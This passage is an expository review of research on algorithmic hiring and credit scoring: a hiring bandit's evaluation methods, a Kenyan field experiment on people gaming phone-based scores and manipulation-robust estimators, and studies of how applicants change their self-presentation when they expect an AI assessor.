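The simplest test includes only people who had an interview. To compare the programs with the recruiters, Li and colleagues trained another model to predict whom the recruiters would choose, and used its predictions as the recruiters' scores. Among interviewees on whom this model and the supervised program disagreed, the company had hired 17% to 20% of those the program favoured and 5% to 8% of those the model favoured. Interviewees whom the recruiters were more likely to pick were no more likely to get the job.

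This comparison uses real outcomes, but it could be unfair to the recruiters. They may be good at rejecting hopeless applicants and poor at ranking the rest, just as a useful credit score can look useless among approved borrowers. Extending the result to all applicants requires assuming that the scores work equally well for people who never got an interview.

*Reweighting* fills in the missing outcomes with those of similar people. Suppose a program chooses 50 economics graduates and 50 theatre graduates. The recruiters interviewed 25 of these economics graduates and hired 8, and they interviewed 5 of the theatre graduates and hired 1. Each economics interviewee stands for two people and each theatre interviewee for ten. The estimate is therefore 8 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 26 hires per hundred interviews. In symbols, when the program and the recruiters choose equally many people,

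$$\text{estimated hiring rate} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{program picks } x\}}{P(\text{recruiters interview } x)}\,Y \;\Big|\; \text{interviewed}\right],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the interview led to a hire. The estimates of 32% and 27% come from this method.

Reweighting requires overlap, and Li and colleagues found that none of the programs' picks had an estimated chance of an interview at or near zero. Even so, rare types of people can make the estimate unstable. In the example, one more theatre hire would raise the estimate from 26% to 36%.

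Reweighting also assumes that recruiters don't act on anything relevant that is missing from the data, which is called the no-confounder assumption. If the five theatre graduates got interviews because of something impressive that the data don't contain, they are a poor guide to the other 45. The assumption is more believable here than in most lending records. The recruiters never met the applicants, and they generally didn't see cover letters or résumé layouts because the company's software reduced each application to standard fields. They did see some details that the researchers didn't, such as the name of a university where the researchers' data had only its rank.

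The third approach tests this assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th. If screeners could recognise hidden quality, the strict ones would pass only the strongest people, and their interviewees would do better. Li and colleagues found no sign of this. If anything, the lenient screeners' interviewees did slightly better.

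They also used screeners' leniency as an instrument to study marginal applicants, who get an interview from a lenient screener but not from a strict one. Among these applicants, those with high scores from either program were more likely to get the job than those with low scores. Those with high bandit scores were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high supervised scores were less likely to be. The company could therefore improve its hiring rate by following either program in borderline cases.

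As with loan officers assigned by rotation, this method works only if screeners affect hiring just through the decision to grant an interview. It also requires that lenient screeners pass everyone strict ones would pass. Li and colleagues checked this second condition indirectly and found that lenient and strict screeners ranked applicants similarly.

These results are the best evidence in the study against hidden selection, but they cover a narrow group. Even lenient screeners reject most people, so the instrument provides little evidence about applicants whom no screener would pass. The estimate of 27% depends partly on these applicants, because the bandit searches for unusual applicants. The evidence that the programs beat the recruiters in borderline cases is therefore stronger than the evidence for the full gap between 10% and 27%.

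Whether an applicant is hired also depends on the company's judgement. If interviewers prefer a certain kind of person, a program trained to predict hires will learn to score such people higher. Li and colleagues had job ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period. In the limited performance data, the workers recruiters had preferred tended to have worse ratings and fewer promotions, which does not support the idea that recruiters were giving up easy hires to get better workers.

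### Exploring with someone else's interviews

Li and colleagues' bandit could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, whereas a bandit used in practice would learn from everyone it chose to interview. In their example, the bandit selects 50 theatre graduates, but the records contain interviews with only 5. Its bonus for theatre graduates then stays too high, and it keeps choosing them for longer than it would in practice. If the recruiters had picked the best five, the bandit would also overestimate the rest.

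The test therefore provides little evidence about the main advantage of exploration, which is better decisions later. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either program learned over the 16 months. To study learning, they ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until every one of them would get the job. The bandit detected the change much sooner than the supervised program, which interviewed few Black applicants and so had little data on it. When they instead made a group's quality fall, the bandit interviewed far fewer minority applicants once it had detected the change. In the simulations the researchers decided who would succeed, so the programs could learn from everyone they picked.

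### Résumés written for a different reader

In the conclusion of *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues say that if every firm explored, firms would compete for the same overlooked candidates, and new patterns of demand might eventually change which skills people acquire. The main text doesn't discuss another possible reaction, that applicants might change their résumés to suit the program.

Their data can't show how applicants would respond to a different process, because all 88,666 people applied under the company's existing one. Each method estimates what would have happened if someone else had read the same applications. Reweighting changes how much each application counts and the instrument changes who reads it, but the contents stay the same. Random assignment to screeners doesn't help, because applicants didn't choose their screener and had no reason to tailor their applications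 to a strict or lenient one. A larger set of old applications would have the same limitation.

How applicants respond might depend on which program the company used. A supervised program rewards people for looking like past successes. Li and colleagues mention an audit of another résumé screener, which found that it most favoured people who were called Jared or had played lacrosse at high school. Applicants who learned this could easily add lacrosse to their résumés. An exploration bonus instead goes to people with unusual features, whether or not those features relate to the job. In the theatre example, an economics graduate who added a theatre qualification would gain almost as much from the bonus as from their predicted chance of being hired.

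The bandit would partly correct this itself. As the company interviewed more people with theatre qualifications, the bonus would shrink and the prediction would adjust to how well they did. But the company would pay for those interviews, and applicants could move on to another rare qualification. The imitators would also distort what the bandit learned about real theatre graduates. If the imitators did badly in interviews, the bandit might stop choosing the overlooked people whom exploration was supposed to find.

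How serious this would be depends on what applicants know and can change. Few people could work out which qualifications are rare in a company's files. A degree is expensive and easy for an employer to check, but applicants can more easily change which internships and short courses they take and which jobs they apply for. A company could measure the effect by telling a random group of potential applicants about the bonus before they apply, then comparing their applications and interview results with everyone else's.

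## A field experiment on gaming a phone-based score in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report an experiment of this kind with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They also tested a scoring rule they designed to withstand gaming, and they know of no earlier field test of such a rule.

They modelled their experiment on *digital credit*, small loans that an app grants based on how people use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. Some borrowers already try to game the apps. In one case from 2015, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 in a day.

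### The app and the payments

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so they paid participants instead. Their app, Smart Sensing, ran in the background and turned records of calls, texts, battery level and app use into more than 1,000 indicators. The researchers also surveyed participants at enrollment about their income and other characteristics.

Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge", which the researchers assigned at random. There were three kinds:

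- A *control* challenge paid a flat amount, whatever the person did.
- A *simple* challenge paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The behaviour and the rate were random, and a few challenges deducted money instead.
- A *complex* challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person was, for example, a high earner. The guess came from a formula with at most three behaviours.

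A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent. The average payout in a complex challenge was around $4, close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time.

The control weeks showed how people used their phones when they had nothing to gain from changing. The simple challenges measured how much people changed each behaviour when they were paid to, and the complex ones tested whole scoring rules.

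### Why the best predictor can be the wrong one to use

In the researchers' model, a person has a natural level of each behaviour, $x$, and faces a rule that pays $\alpha + \beta^\top x^*$ for the behaviour they actually show, $x^*$. Changing behaviour costs them $\tfrac12 (x^*-x)^\top C\,(x^*-x)$, where the matrix $C$ holds the manipulation costs. The choice that leaves them best off is

$$x^* = x + C^{-1}\beta.$$

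With a single behaviour, the change equals the weight divided by the cost parameter. If a rule pays 2 cents per call and the cost parameter is 0.5, a person makes four extra calls. Each extra call is more of a nuisance than the last, and at the fourth the added nuisance equals the 2 cents.

An invented example shows how this affects a lender. Suppose the lender sets loan sizes using the number of texts a customer sends and the number of different people who call them. On each behaviour, half the customers are one unit above average and half are one unit below, and the two behaviours are unrelated. The right loan is $3 larger for each unit of texting and $2 larger for each unit of callers, so texting is the better predictor. Nobody can fake callers, but half the customers fake texts, adding two units for every dollar the lender adds to the loan per unit of texting. The other half never fake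 texts.

A standard regression gives weights of 3 and 2, which fit the old data perfectly. Once the lender uses this rule, the gamers add six units of texts, which raises their loans by $18. The lender can cut all loans by the average gain of $9, but then the gamers still get $9 too much and everyone else gets $9 too little. The researchers call these differences in how much people game *manipulation noise*, and a uniform cut can't correct for them.

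Their *strategy-robust* estimator chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \alpha - \beta^\top(x + C_i^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $y$ is the right decision for a person and $C_i$ is that person's cost matrix. Ordinary regression has only $x$ in the inner bracket. The extra term means that the estimator judges each set of weights on the behaviour those weights would cause.

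In the example, it gives texts a weight of 1 and callers a weight of 2. The gamers now add only two units, which makes loans $1 too large or too small after the cut. Undervaluing honest texting causes another $2 error. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily, is $2.24.

LASSO, the usual way to make a regression more cautious, adds a penalty proportional to the size of the weights. This protects against reading too much into a small sample, but it penalises a behaviour that anyone can fake at the same rate as one that nobody can. The table shows how LASSO changes the example, with the cut for average gaming applied to every rule.

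| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on callers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 3 | 2 | $9.00 |
| LASSO, moderate penalty | 2 | 1 | $4.24 |
| LASSO, strong penalty | 1 | 0 | $3.00 |
| Callers only | 0 | 2 | $3.00 |
| Strategy-robust | 1 | 2 | $2.24 |

LASSO shrinks both weights by the same amount, so the weight on callers, the reliable behaviour, reaches zero first. No penalty brings its error below about $2.92. Björkegren and colleagues report the same pattern in their own two-behaviour simulation. The table also shows why the lender shouldn't drop every behaviour that people can fake. Texts still contain information as long as the rule pays too little for them to make large-scale faking worthwhile.

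### What faking each behaviour costs

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate costs for 64 behaviours. The last column below shows the formula's results for a rule that pays one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Cost parameter | Predicted extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
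| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are much easier to fake than calls, which cost more and take longer. Incoming calls are more than twice as hard to fake as outgoing ones, because someone else has to make them. The difference is tiny for texts, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies.

Participants changed complex behaviours less than simple ones. The cost parameter for day-to-day variation in the number of texts sent on weekdays is 28, about 800 times the parameter for the number of texts. This ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because raising a measure of variation by one unit takes more than one text. But it is also less obvious how to raise the variation than how to send more texts.

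The individual estimates are imprecise. A direct comparison of incentive levels found 24.5 extra texts for each cent of incentive, with a standard error of 16.1. Paying for one behaviour sometimes changed another. People who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them. The model allows for such side effects, but the researchers could measure few of them precisely and set them all to zero. The model's assumption that behaviour changes in proportion to the incentive fit the data fairly well, although people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

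People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the rest, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation.

A lender that can't run such an experiment might ask people to guess. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers and 13 of them experts in relevant fields, how Kenyans would respond to various payments. The correlation between the guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, a rule for predicting income that used the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement over LASSO that was possible with the measured costs. The guesses didn't help with predicting intelligence.

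### The robust rule against LASSO

In the final weeks, the researchers tested rules for eight targets, including income, marital status and the score on an intelligence test. They randomly assigned people to a LASSO rule or a strategy-robust one, and either hid the formula or disclosed it. People who saw the formula also got a calculator, with sliders, that showed what they would earn from different behaviour.

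For income, the LASSO rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and paid 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per call and deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It dropped the payment for texts received and instead deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that is somewhat harder to fake.

The table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received given their true characteristics, averaged over all eight targets.

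| | LASSO | Strategy-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, nothing to gain | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule is slightly worse when nobody games the score and clearly better when people know the formula. The gap of 51 cents in the bottom row would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two rules were equally good. For income alone, with fewer than 100 weekly observations per disclosed rule, the gap was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance.

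Disclosing the standard rule, LASSO, cut its performance by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points, plausible range 11% to 34%). The disclosed robust rule performed 9.3% worse than the hidden LASSO rule (standard error 4.2 points, plausible range 1% to 18%). The researchers made this comparison because they had in mind a company that now keeps a standard rule secret and would adopt the robust rule and disclose it at the same time. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed robust rule performed about 11% worse.

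These percentages may not apply to other scores. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose targets partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, a criterion that was not in their registered plan. This favours targets for which gaming matters. The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as using the data. A lender with a more accurate score could lose more accuracy to gaming.

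A further check supports the robust rule more than it supports the 23% figure. The researchers had estimated the costs partly from people who later faced the rules, which could make the robust rule look better than it is, so they repeated the comparison without anyone who had earlier faced a simple challenge for a behaviour in the rule. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still had the lower error, at $4.11 against $4.68 for LASSO. But LASSO's error was $5.12 when its formula was hidden, so disclosure did not measurably increase its error in this group. The hidden figure has a standard error of 45 cents and rose by more than a dollar when about a seventh of the observations were excluded, which suggests that a few people or rules strongly influence it.

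The model was also much better for designing rules than for forecasting how much people would game them. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rules, far above the actual $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was close. One possible reason is that payments were capped at 1,000 shillings, so extreme gaming earned nothing extra, whereas the formula for $x^*$ has no such limit. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that exact estimates of gaming costs may not be essential, as long as the estimator avoids weights that invite gaming.

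The researchers also used the measured costs to simulate a simpler alternative to the robust rule, in which LASSO could choose only from the half of behaviours that were hardest to fake. For income, this restriction reduced LASSO's predicted error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the robust rule's $3.59. For intelligence, it made LASSO marginally worse because it removed useful predictors. A lender could therefore get much of the robust rule's benefit in some cases by excluding the behaviours that are easiest to fake, but it would still need some idea of which those are.

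### Why not keep the rule secret and retrain?

Hiding the formula worked rather well in the experiment. The error of the hidden LASSO rules was only 3% higher than in the control weeks. People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong: 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded, compared with about a quarter when people could see the formula. For instance, people told to look like high earners appeared to send more texts, even though the rule deducted money for texting.

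But each challenge lasted only a week, and the researchers made sure that nobody faced a hidden rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same target. A real lender uses its score for months or years, and its customers talk to each other. Björkegren and colleagues doubt that a rule would stay secret under those conditions, and worry that secrecy would fail without warning, as it did for the lender that lost $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also conflicts with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

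Companies usually keep their rules secret and retrain them repeatedly, but retraining corrects a rule only after people have exploited it. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), points out that this is a particular problem when feedback is noisy or takes years to arrive, as it does when a lender waits for defaults.

Retraining may also cycle between rules, as it did for the toy lender that rewarded low card use. The researchers simulated a rule based on three behaviours, the most predictive of which was the easiest to fake. The first rule had a mean squared error of 0.25 on the old data and about 4,200 in use. Over the next few rounds, the error swung between about 1,490 and 4,200 as retraining cut the weight on the gamed behaviour and then restored it. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 6.9.

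Retraining compares better with the robust rule if the lender keeps its old data. When the researchers retrained on everything collected so far, the error fell to 10 by the second round of retraining and eventually settled at 7.2, close to the robust rule. The lender still goes through two disastrous rounds first. In a separate simulation using the costs from Kenya, retrained LASSO rules came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence. The same model greatly overpredicted the gaming of LASSO rules in the field, so it may also exaggerate this deterioration. The case against retraining is based on theory and simulation, because no participant faced a retrained rule. The argument against relying on secrecy comes mostly from what has happened to lenders outside the experiment.

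### What a learning lender could use

Basu and colleagues' performative policy gradient takes as given how people's behaviour changes with the policy's parameters. The measured costs could supply this information, since for a linear score $C^{-1}$ contains exactly that. The researchers paid for 64 behaviours one at a time and could then predict how people would respond to any combination of weights on them, without testing each combination on real people.

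This simplification depends on the rule being linear, so that every extra call earns the same amount regardless of the rest of the file. A neural network might reward an extra call only for people with a low balance and few missed payments, so incentives would differ between customers and change with their behaviour. The disclosed formulas were also very short, yet people still needed a calculator. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, report user studies in which people seem to misjudge how much each feature counts, and show that such mistakes can either help or hurt the firm. A learner that assumes people calculate perfectly could therefore err in either direction.

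Each participant in Kenya also faced a fixed rule for one week and a new challenge the next, so they had no reason to mislead the algorithm to get better terms later, as a cardholder might. They also had little time to practise. Over a year, borrowers might find an app that sends texts automatically, which would make the measured cost of a text obsolete.

Using cash rewards instead of loans avoided most of the difficulties of lending. The researchers knew everyone's true income from the survey, so they had no selective labels. Texting more doesn't raise anyone's income, so nearly every response was gaming, and the experiment didn't test rules that encourage people to pay off debt. Participants kept the money, which probably made $4 more tempting than a $4 loan. A payment also didn't affect the characteristic that the rule was trying to predict, whereas a loan can change whether the borrower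 defaults. Bong distinguishes predicting a label accurately under manipulation from choosing whom to treat based on the effect of the treatment. A lender could use the Kenyan method to stop people from faking a high income and still lend to people whom a loan would harm.

A lender already using a score could measure costs by randomly varying the score's weights, and Björkegren and colleagues derive a version of their estimator for this case. This version is more sensitive to errors in the model, because the lender never sees how customers behave when they have nothing to gain. The researchers also adapt the method to applicants who apply only once. When they kept one randomly chosen incentivised week per person and averaged the results over many random draws, the costs were almost identical to the original estimates. A lender would have only one such sample, so its estimates would be noisier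 than that average.

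## Experiments with job applicants who expect an AI assessor

In Kenya, people who couldn't see the scoring formula often changed their phone use in the wrong direction. Job applicants face a similar problem when an employer says that an AI will assess them but doesn't say what it looks for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that, across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI rather than a person to assess them. The researchers call this the *AI assessment effect*.

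### What applicants report about themselves

The researchers first surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by Equalture, a recruitment software company. The company hadn't mentioned who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), the average guess was 4.69. Applicants who suspected more involvement by an algorithm also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so the suspicion accounts for less than 2% of the variation in reported adjustment. The suspicion may not have caused the adjustment, since an anxious applicant might both wonder more about the assessor and try harder to please it.

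In a pilot study on Upwork, a platform for freelancers, the researchers advertised two identical event planner jobs, naming an AI as the assessor in one advertisement and a human in the other. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). Across the 278 applications, the average self-rating was 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the job with the human assessor. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the assessor made no difference.

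The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which job, so they sent invitations in alternating batches. Most of the 1,861 people they invited didn't apply. If AI assessment put off intuitive freelancers in particular, the averages would differ even if nobody changed their answer. The question also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, and few real application forms ask for this so openly.

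Online experiments with random assignment found the same effect. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with statements describing an analytical approach averaged 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. For statements describing an intuitive approach, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82.

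Study 3 added a group who described themselves without any assessment. Their average for an analytical approach was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. Participants who faced both kinds of assessor, at least four days apart, averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human.

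In a representative US sample of 1,166 people, knowing more about AI made no measurable difference to the effect. Of the many traits the researchers tested, only age clearly mattered, with a stronger effect among younger people. With so many tests, that one result could be due to chance.

### What applicants do

Those results are all self-reports, and most concern imaginary applications. In Study 4, people had something to gain, because their answers determined whether they could join an exclusive research pool. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The total is 10 if all four come first, 26 if all four come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. Three later studies used the same task with an extra condition. The table shows median totals, and lower totals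 mean a more analytical self-presentation.

| Study | People | AI assessor | Human assessor | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 5a | 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20: AI, after people questioned their expectations of it |
| 5b | 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21: AI, after people gave a reason why it might value intuition |
| 6 | 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19: AI first, with a human making the final decision |

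A two-point difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The ranking is observed behaviour, but it is still a claim people make about themselves. Nobody had to solve a problem or demonstrate any analytical skill, so the experiments show what people emphasise when it matters, but not whether they work differently.

Two other experiments measured whether people applied at all. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied 3,296 real applicants for technology jobs in the United States. They invited most of these applicants to record answers to interview questions and told them whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate the recording. The completion rate was 3 percentage points lower with the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interview format mattered far more. Of those invited to a recorded interview,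 40% completed it, while 68% of those invited to a live online interview took part.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found a clearer effect in a paid experiment with 1,191 people in Britain. Each person wrote a short application and then decided whether to enter it in a contest, once for each of four kinds of evaluation. Entering paid £16 to the best of four candidates and nothing to the rest, while staying out paid £4, so entering had the higher average payoff for anyone with a better than one in four chance of winning. When the language model GPT-4o replaced the human evaluator, the share of women who entered fell from 33.4% to 28.8%, and the share of men from 33.1% to 30.0%. These figures measure only the decision to enter, because the applications were already finished.

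Some of the people who stayed out would have done well. GPT-4o rated women who had avoided competition in an earlier task higher than any other group. These women underestimated their chances, and only 19% of them entered when GPT-4o was the sole evaluator.

### Acting on a belief about the assessor

Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a belief that AI assessors give more weight to analytical traits than to intuition or emotion. In Study 1, participants rated how much the assessor prioritized analytical traits, and the average rating was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Differences in this belief statistically accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical approach. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, so this alone doesn't establish that the beliefs caused the gap.

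Studies 5a and 5b come closer to doing so because the researchers tried to change the belief. In 5a, some participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, then presented themselves much as people did for a human assessor. In 5b, participants read that it was wrong to think algorithms can't process emotion and intuition, and wrote down a reason an algorithm might focus on these qualities. These participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than those who expected a human.

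The extra writing drove some people away in 5a, where 196 dropped out of the group that had to question its expectations, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. Those who stayed may have been unusually willing to reconsider. The instruction in 5b may also have hinted at which answers would win. Still, writing a single sentence reversed the effect, which would be hard to explain if people were reacting only to the presence of a machine.

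An applicant's belief about what AI assessors value can be wrong for the tool an employer uses. The commercial tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment scores interview transcripts on communication and on qualities such as adaptability, dependability, composure and, for some jobs, relationship-building, so an applicant who talks about spreadsheets instead of a difficult colleague may lose points. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) describes candidates who adjust their tone and wording to suit what they think an AI interviewer values. A change in tone of voice can't help them if the tool scores only transcripts. Applicants may also be rewarded for things they don't expect. In the simulations in *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, candidates who used the same language model as the screener were more likely to reach the shortlist.

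A hypothetical case shows how much the belief matters. Suppose a tool gives an application one point for each analytical example and three for each example of working with people, and the applicant has room for ten examples.

| What the applicant knows | Analytical examples | Examples with people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the assessor | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| An AI will assess the application | 7 | 3 | 16 |
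| The tool's exact weights | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Most models of strategic classification, including the one behind the Kenyan experiment, describe only the last row. In the Kenyan model, a person facing weights $\beta$ changes their behaviour by $C^{-1}\beta$, where $C$ holds the costs of changing it. If the person instead believes that the weights are $b$, the change is $C^{-1}b$, and their score changes by

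$$\beta^\top C^{-1} b.$$

This can be negative when $b$ differs from $\beta$, as in the middle row, but not when $b = \beta$, because nobody who knows the rule would make an effort to lower their own score.

In models of hidden rules, such as those of Ghalme and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, people usually have some evidence about the rule. Goergen and colleagues' participants had none and relied on their beliefs about AI in general.

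### Who gets selected

An employer might want people whose average rating for an analytical approach is above 6. Using the answers from Study 3, Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% of participants would meet this threshold if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. Other thresholds gave similar results.

This figure probably overstates the effect on a real employer. People's answers vary from one week to the next, so some would cross the cutoff on a second attempt even with the same assessor. Many employers also pick the best few applicants instead of everyone above a fixed cutoff. If everyone's rating rose by a quarter of a point, those employers would still choose the same people. Their choice changes only if some people adjust more than others. Such differences also made gaming hard to correct in Kenya.

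The study has no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the people who gain a place would be worse employees. *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, warns that thinking styles and personalities could become less diverse. That is possible, but the main results compare averages, and an average can rise without people becoming more alike.

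### When people can see the rule

Publishing the rule would correct false beliefs, but people might still choose a poor response to it. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked 100 people how a relative should spend ten hours improving a college application. Each person saw a chart with the true weights of two or four features, such as the résumé and the cover letter. Each hour spent on a feature added 5 points to it for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four, and 1 after that.

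When the features had similar weights, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. Most people spread their time too evenly. With four unequal features, they spent an average of 4.1 hours too few on the most important one, and 18 of 24 wasted time on the least important one.

These mistakes may have lowered applicants' scores only slightly. With two unequal features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the cover letter. If the résumé had 75% of the weight, which is consistent with that plan, the best plan would raise the total score by 25 points and an even split by 22.5. An employer that assumed perfect responses would be wrong about most people's choices but close on their scores. The small difference could still matter near a cutoff, where qualified applicants might fall just short.

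Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build three known psychological tendencies into the applicant's decision. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge outcomes against a rough personal reference point, and misjudge probabilities. For the last of these, the model replaces the true chance of acceptance $p$ with

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

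With $\gamma = 0.6$, a 5% chance feels like 13% and an 80% chance feels like 60%. People with a small chance of success may therefore try too hard, and people with a good chance may not try.

A decision-maker that expects perfectly rational applicants can make two kinds of error. *Over-defence* means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen, as when a lender raises its cutoff and refuses honest applicants who don't bother to raise their scores. *Under-defence* means failing to guard against people who change their features more than a rational applicant would.

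In simulations with credit data, a classifier designed for rational applicants was right 76.1% of the time when they behaved rationally and 69.5% when they didn't. Lv and colleagues' classifier was right 77.0% and 82.4% of the time, respectively. But they generated the irrational behaviour from the kinds of tendencies their classifier was designed to handle, so the test favours it. The results show that a wrong model of applicants can make a classifier less accurate, but not that Lv and colleagues' model describes real applicants.

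### Advice from a language model

Applicants who don't know the scoring rule can also ask a chatbot. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared the advice of three OpenAI models with theoretical best responses in five settings, each with 1,000 simulated applicants. The theoretical applicants responded to the rule itself, while the language models were given only a description of the task and the person, and recommended how much effort to put into each feature. The table shows the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

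| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Advice from a language model can lead to a higher score than the theoretical response, because the theoretical response weighs the score against the effort required, and the models sometimes recommended more effort than the result was worth. In hiring, nearly all the effort in the theoretical response goes into computer skills, while GPT-5 recommended dividing most of the effort between computer skills and education.

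The loan results don't support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for people who follow advice like GPT-5's. The theoretical applicants put most of their effort into having more real-estate loans, because the lender's rule happened to reward it. GPT-5 recommended earning more and owing less, which barely affected the score.

That advice may have been better for the lender. In one version of the test, a neural network trained on repayment records stood in for borrowers' true creditworthiness, while the lender kept its simpler rule. GPT-5's advice improved creditworthiness by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response. The network learned from correlations, so this doesn't prove that the simulated borrowers would repay more often. But it illustrates how sensible advice can lead to improvement that a crude rule doesn't reward.

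The advice also varied from person to person, so its effect is harder for a lender to correct than the single response the theory predicts for a linear rule. No real person took part in the study, and the simulated applicants followed every recommendation exactly. Real applicants might ignore advice to spend years on another degree and ask the chatbot to rewrite their résumé instead.

### Telling applicants about the AI

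Employers can't always avoid the AI assessment effect by not telling applicants that AI will assess them. In June 2025, Goergen and colleagues listed three laws that require organisations to be open about AI assessment: the European Union's AI Act, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act and New York City's Local Law 144. The scope and starting dates of such laws can change, so the list may be out of date.

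When applicants are told only that AI will assess them, as in most of these experiments, they have to guess what earns a high score. An employer could also explain what the tool scores, which might correct the belief that only analytical people do well. A broad list of competencies might be a reasonable compromise, since applicants would learn which experience is relevant without getting a formula to game.

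Human oversight helps only partly. Irlenbusch and colleagues note that the AI Act requires it for hiring systems. In Study 6, people who expected AI to be involved but a human to make the final decision still presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected only a human. In the British experiment, when GPT-4o decided after seeing a human's scores, women still entered less often than when only a human was involved. When a human decided after seeing GPT-4o's scores, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

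### A policy that keeps learning

None of these experiments included a program that updated its rule in response to what applicants did. The participants faced one or two assessments and had no results to learn from. The studies therefore measure how people react to being told that an AI will assess them, not how they react to a particular policy.

The problem could be easier for a learning program if applicants react in the same way to every AI. Their behaviour would change once, when the employer announces that an AI will assess them, and then stay the same whichever policy the program adopts. A program trained on applications written for human recruiters, like the hiring bandit that Li and colleagues tested, might do badly at first. After retraining on new applications, it would face an exogenous environment again.

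Beliefs probably don't stay fixed, though. Applicants compare results, careers advisers pass on tips, and chatbots change their advice with each new version. A simple way to write this is

$$b_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,b_t + \kappa\,\beta_t,$$

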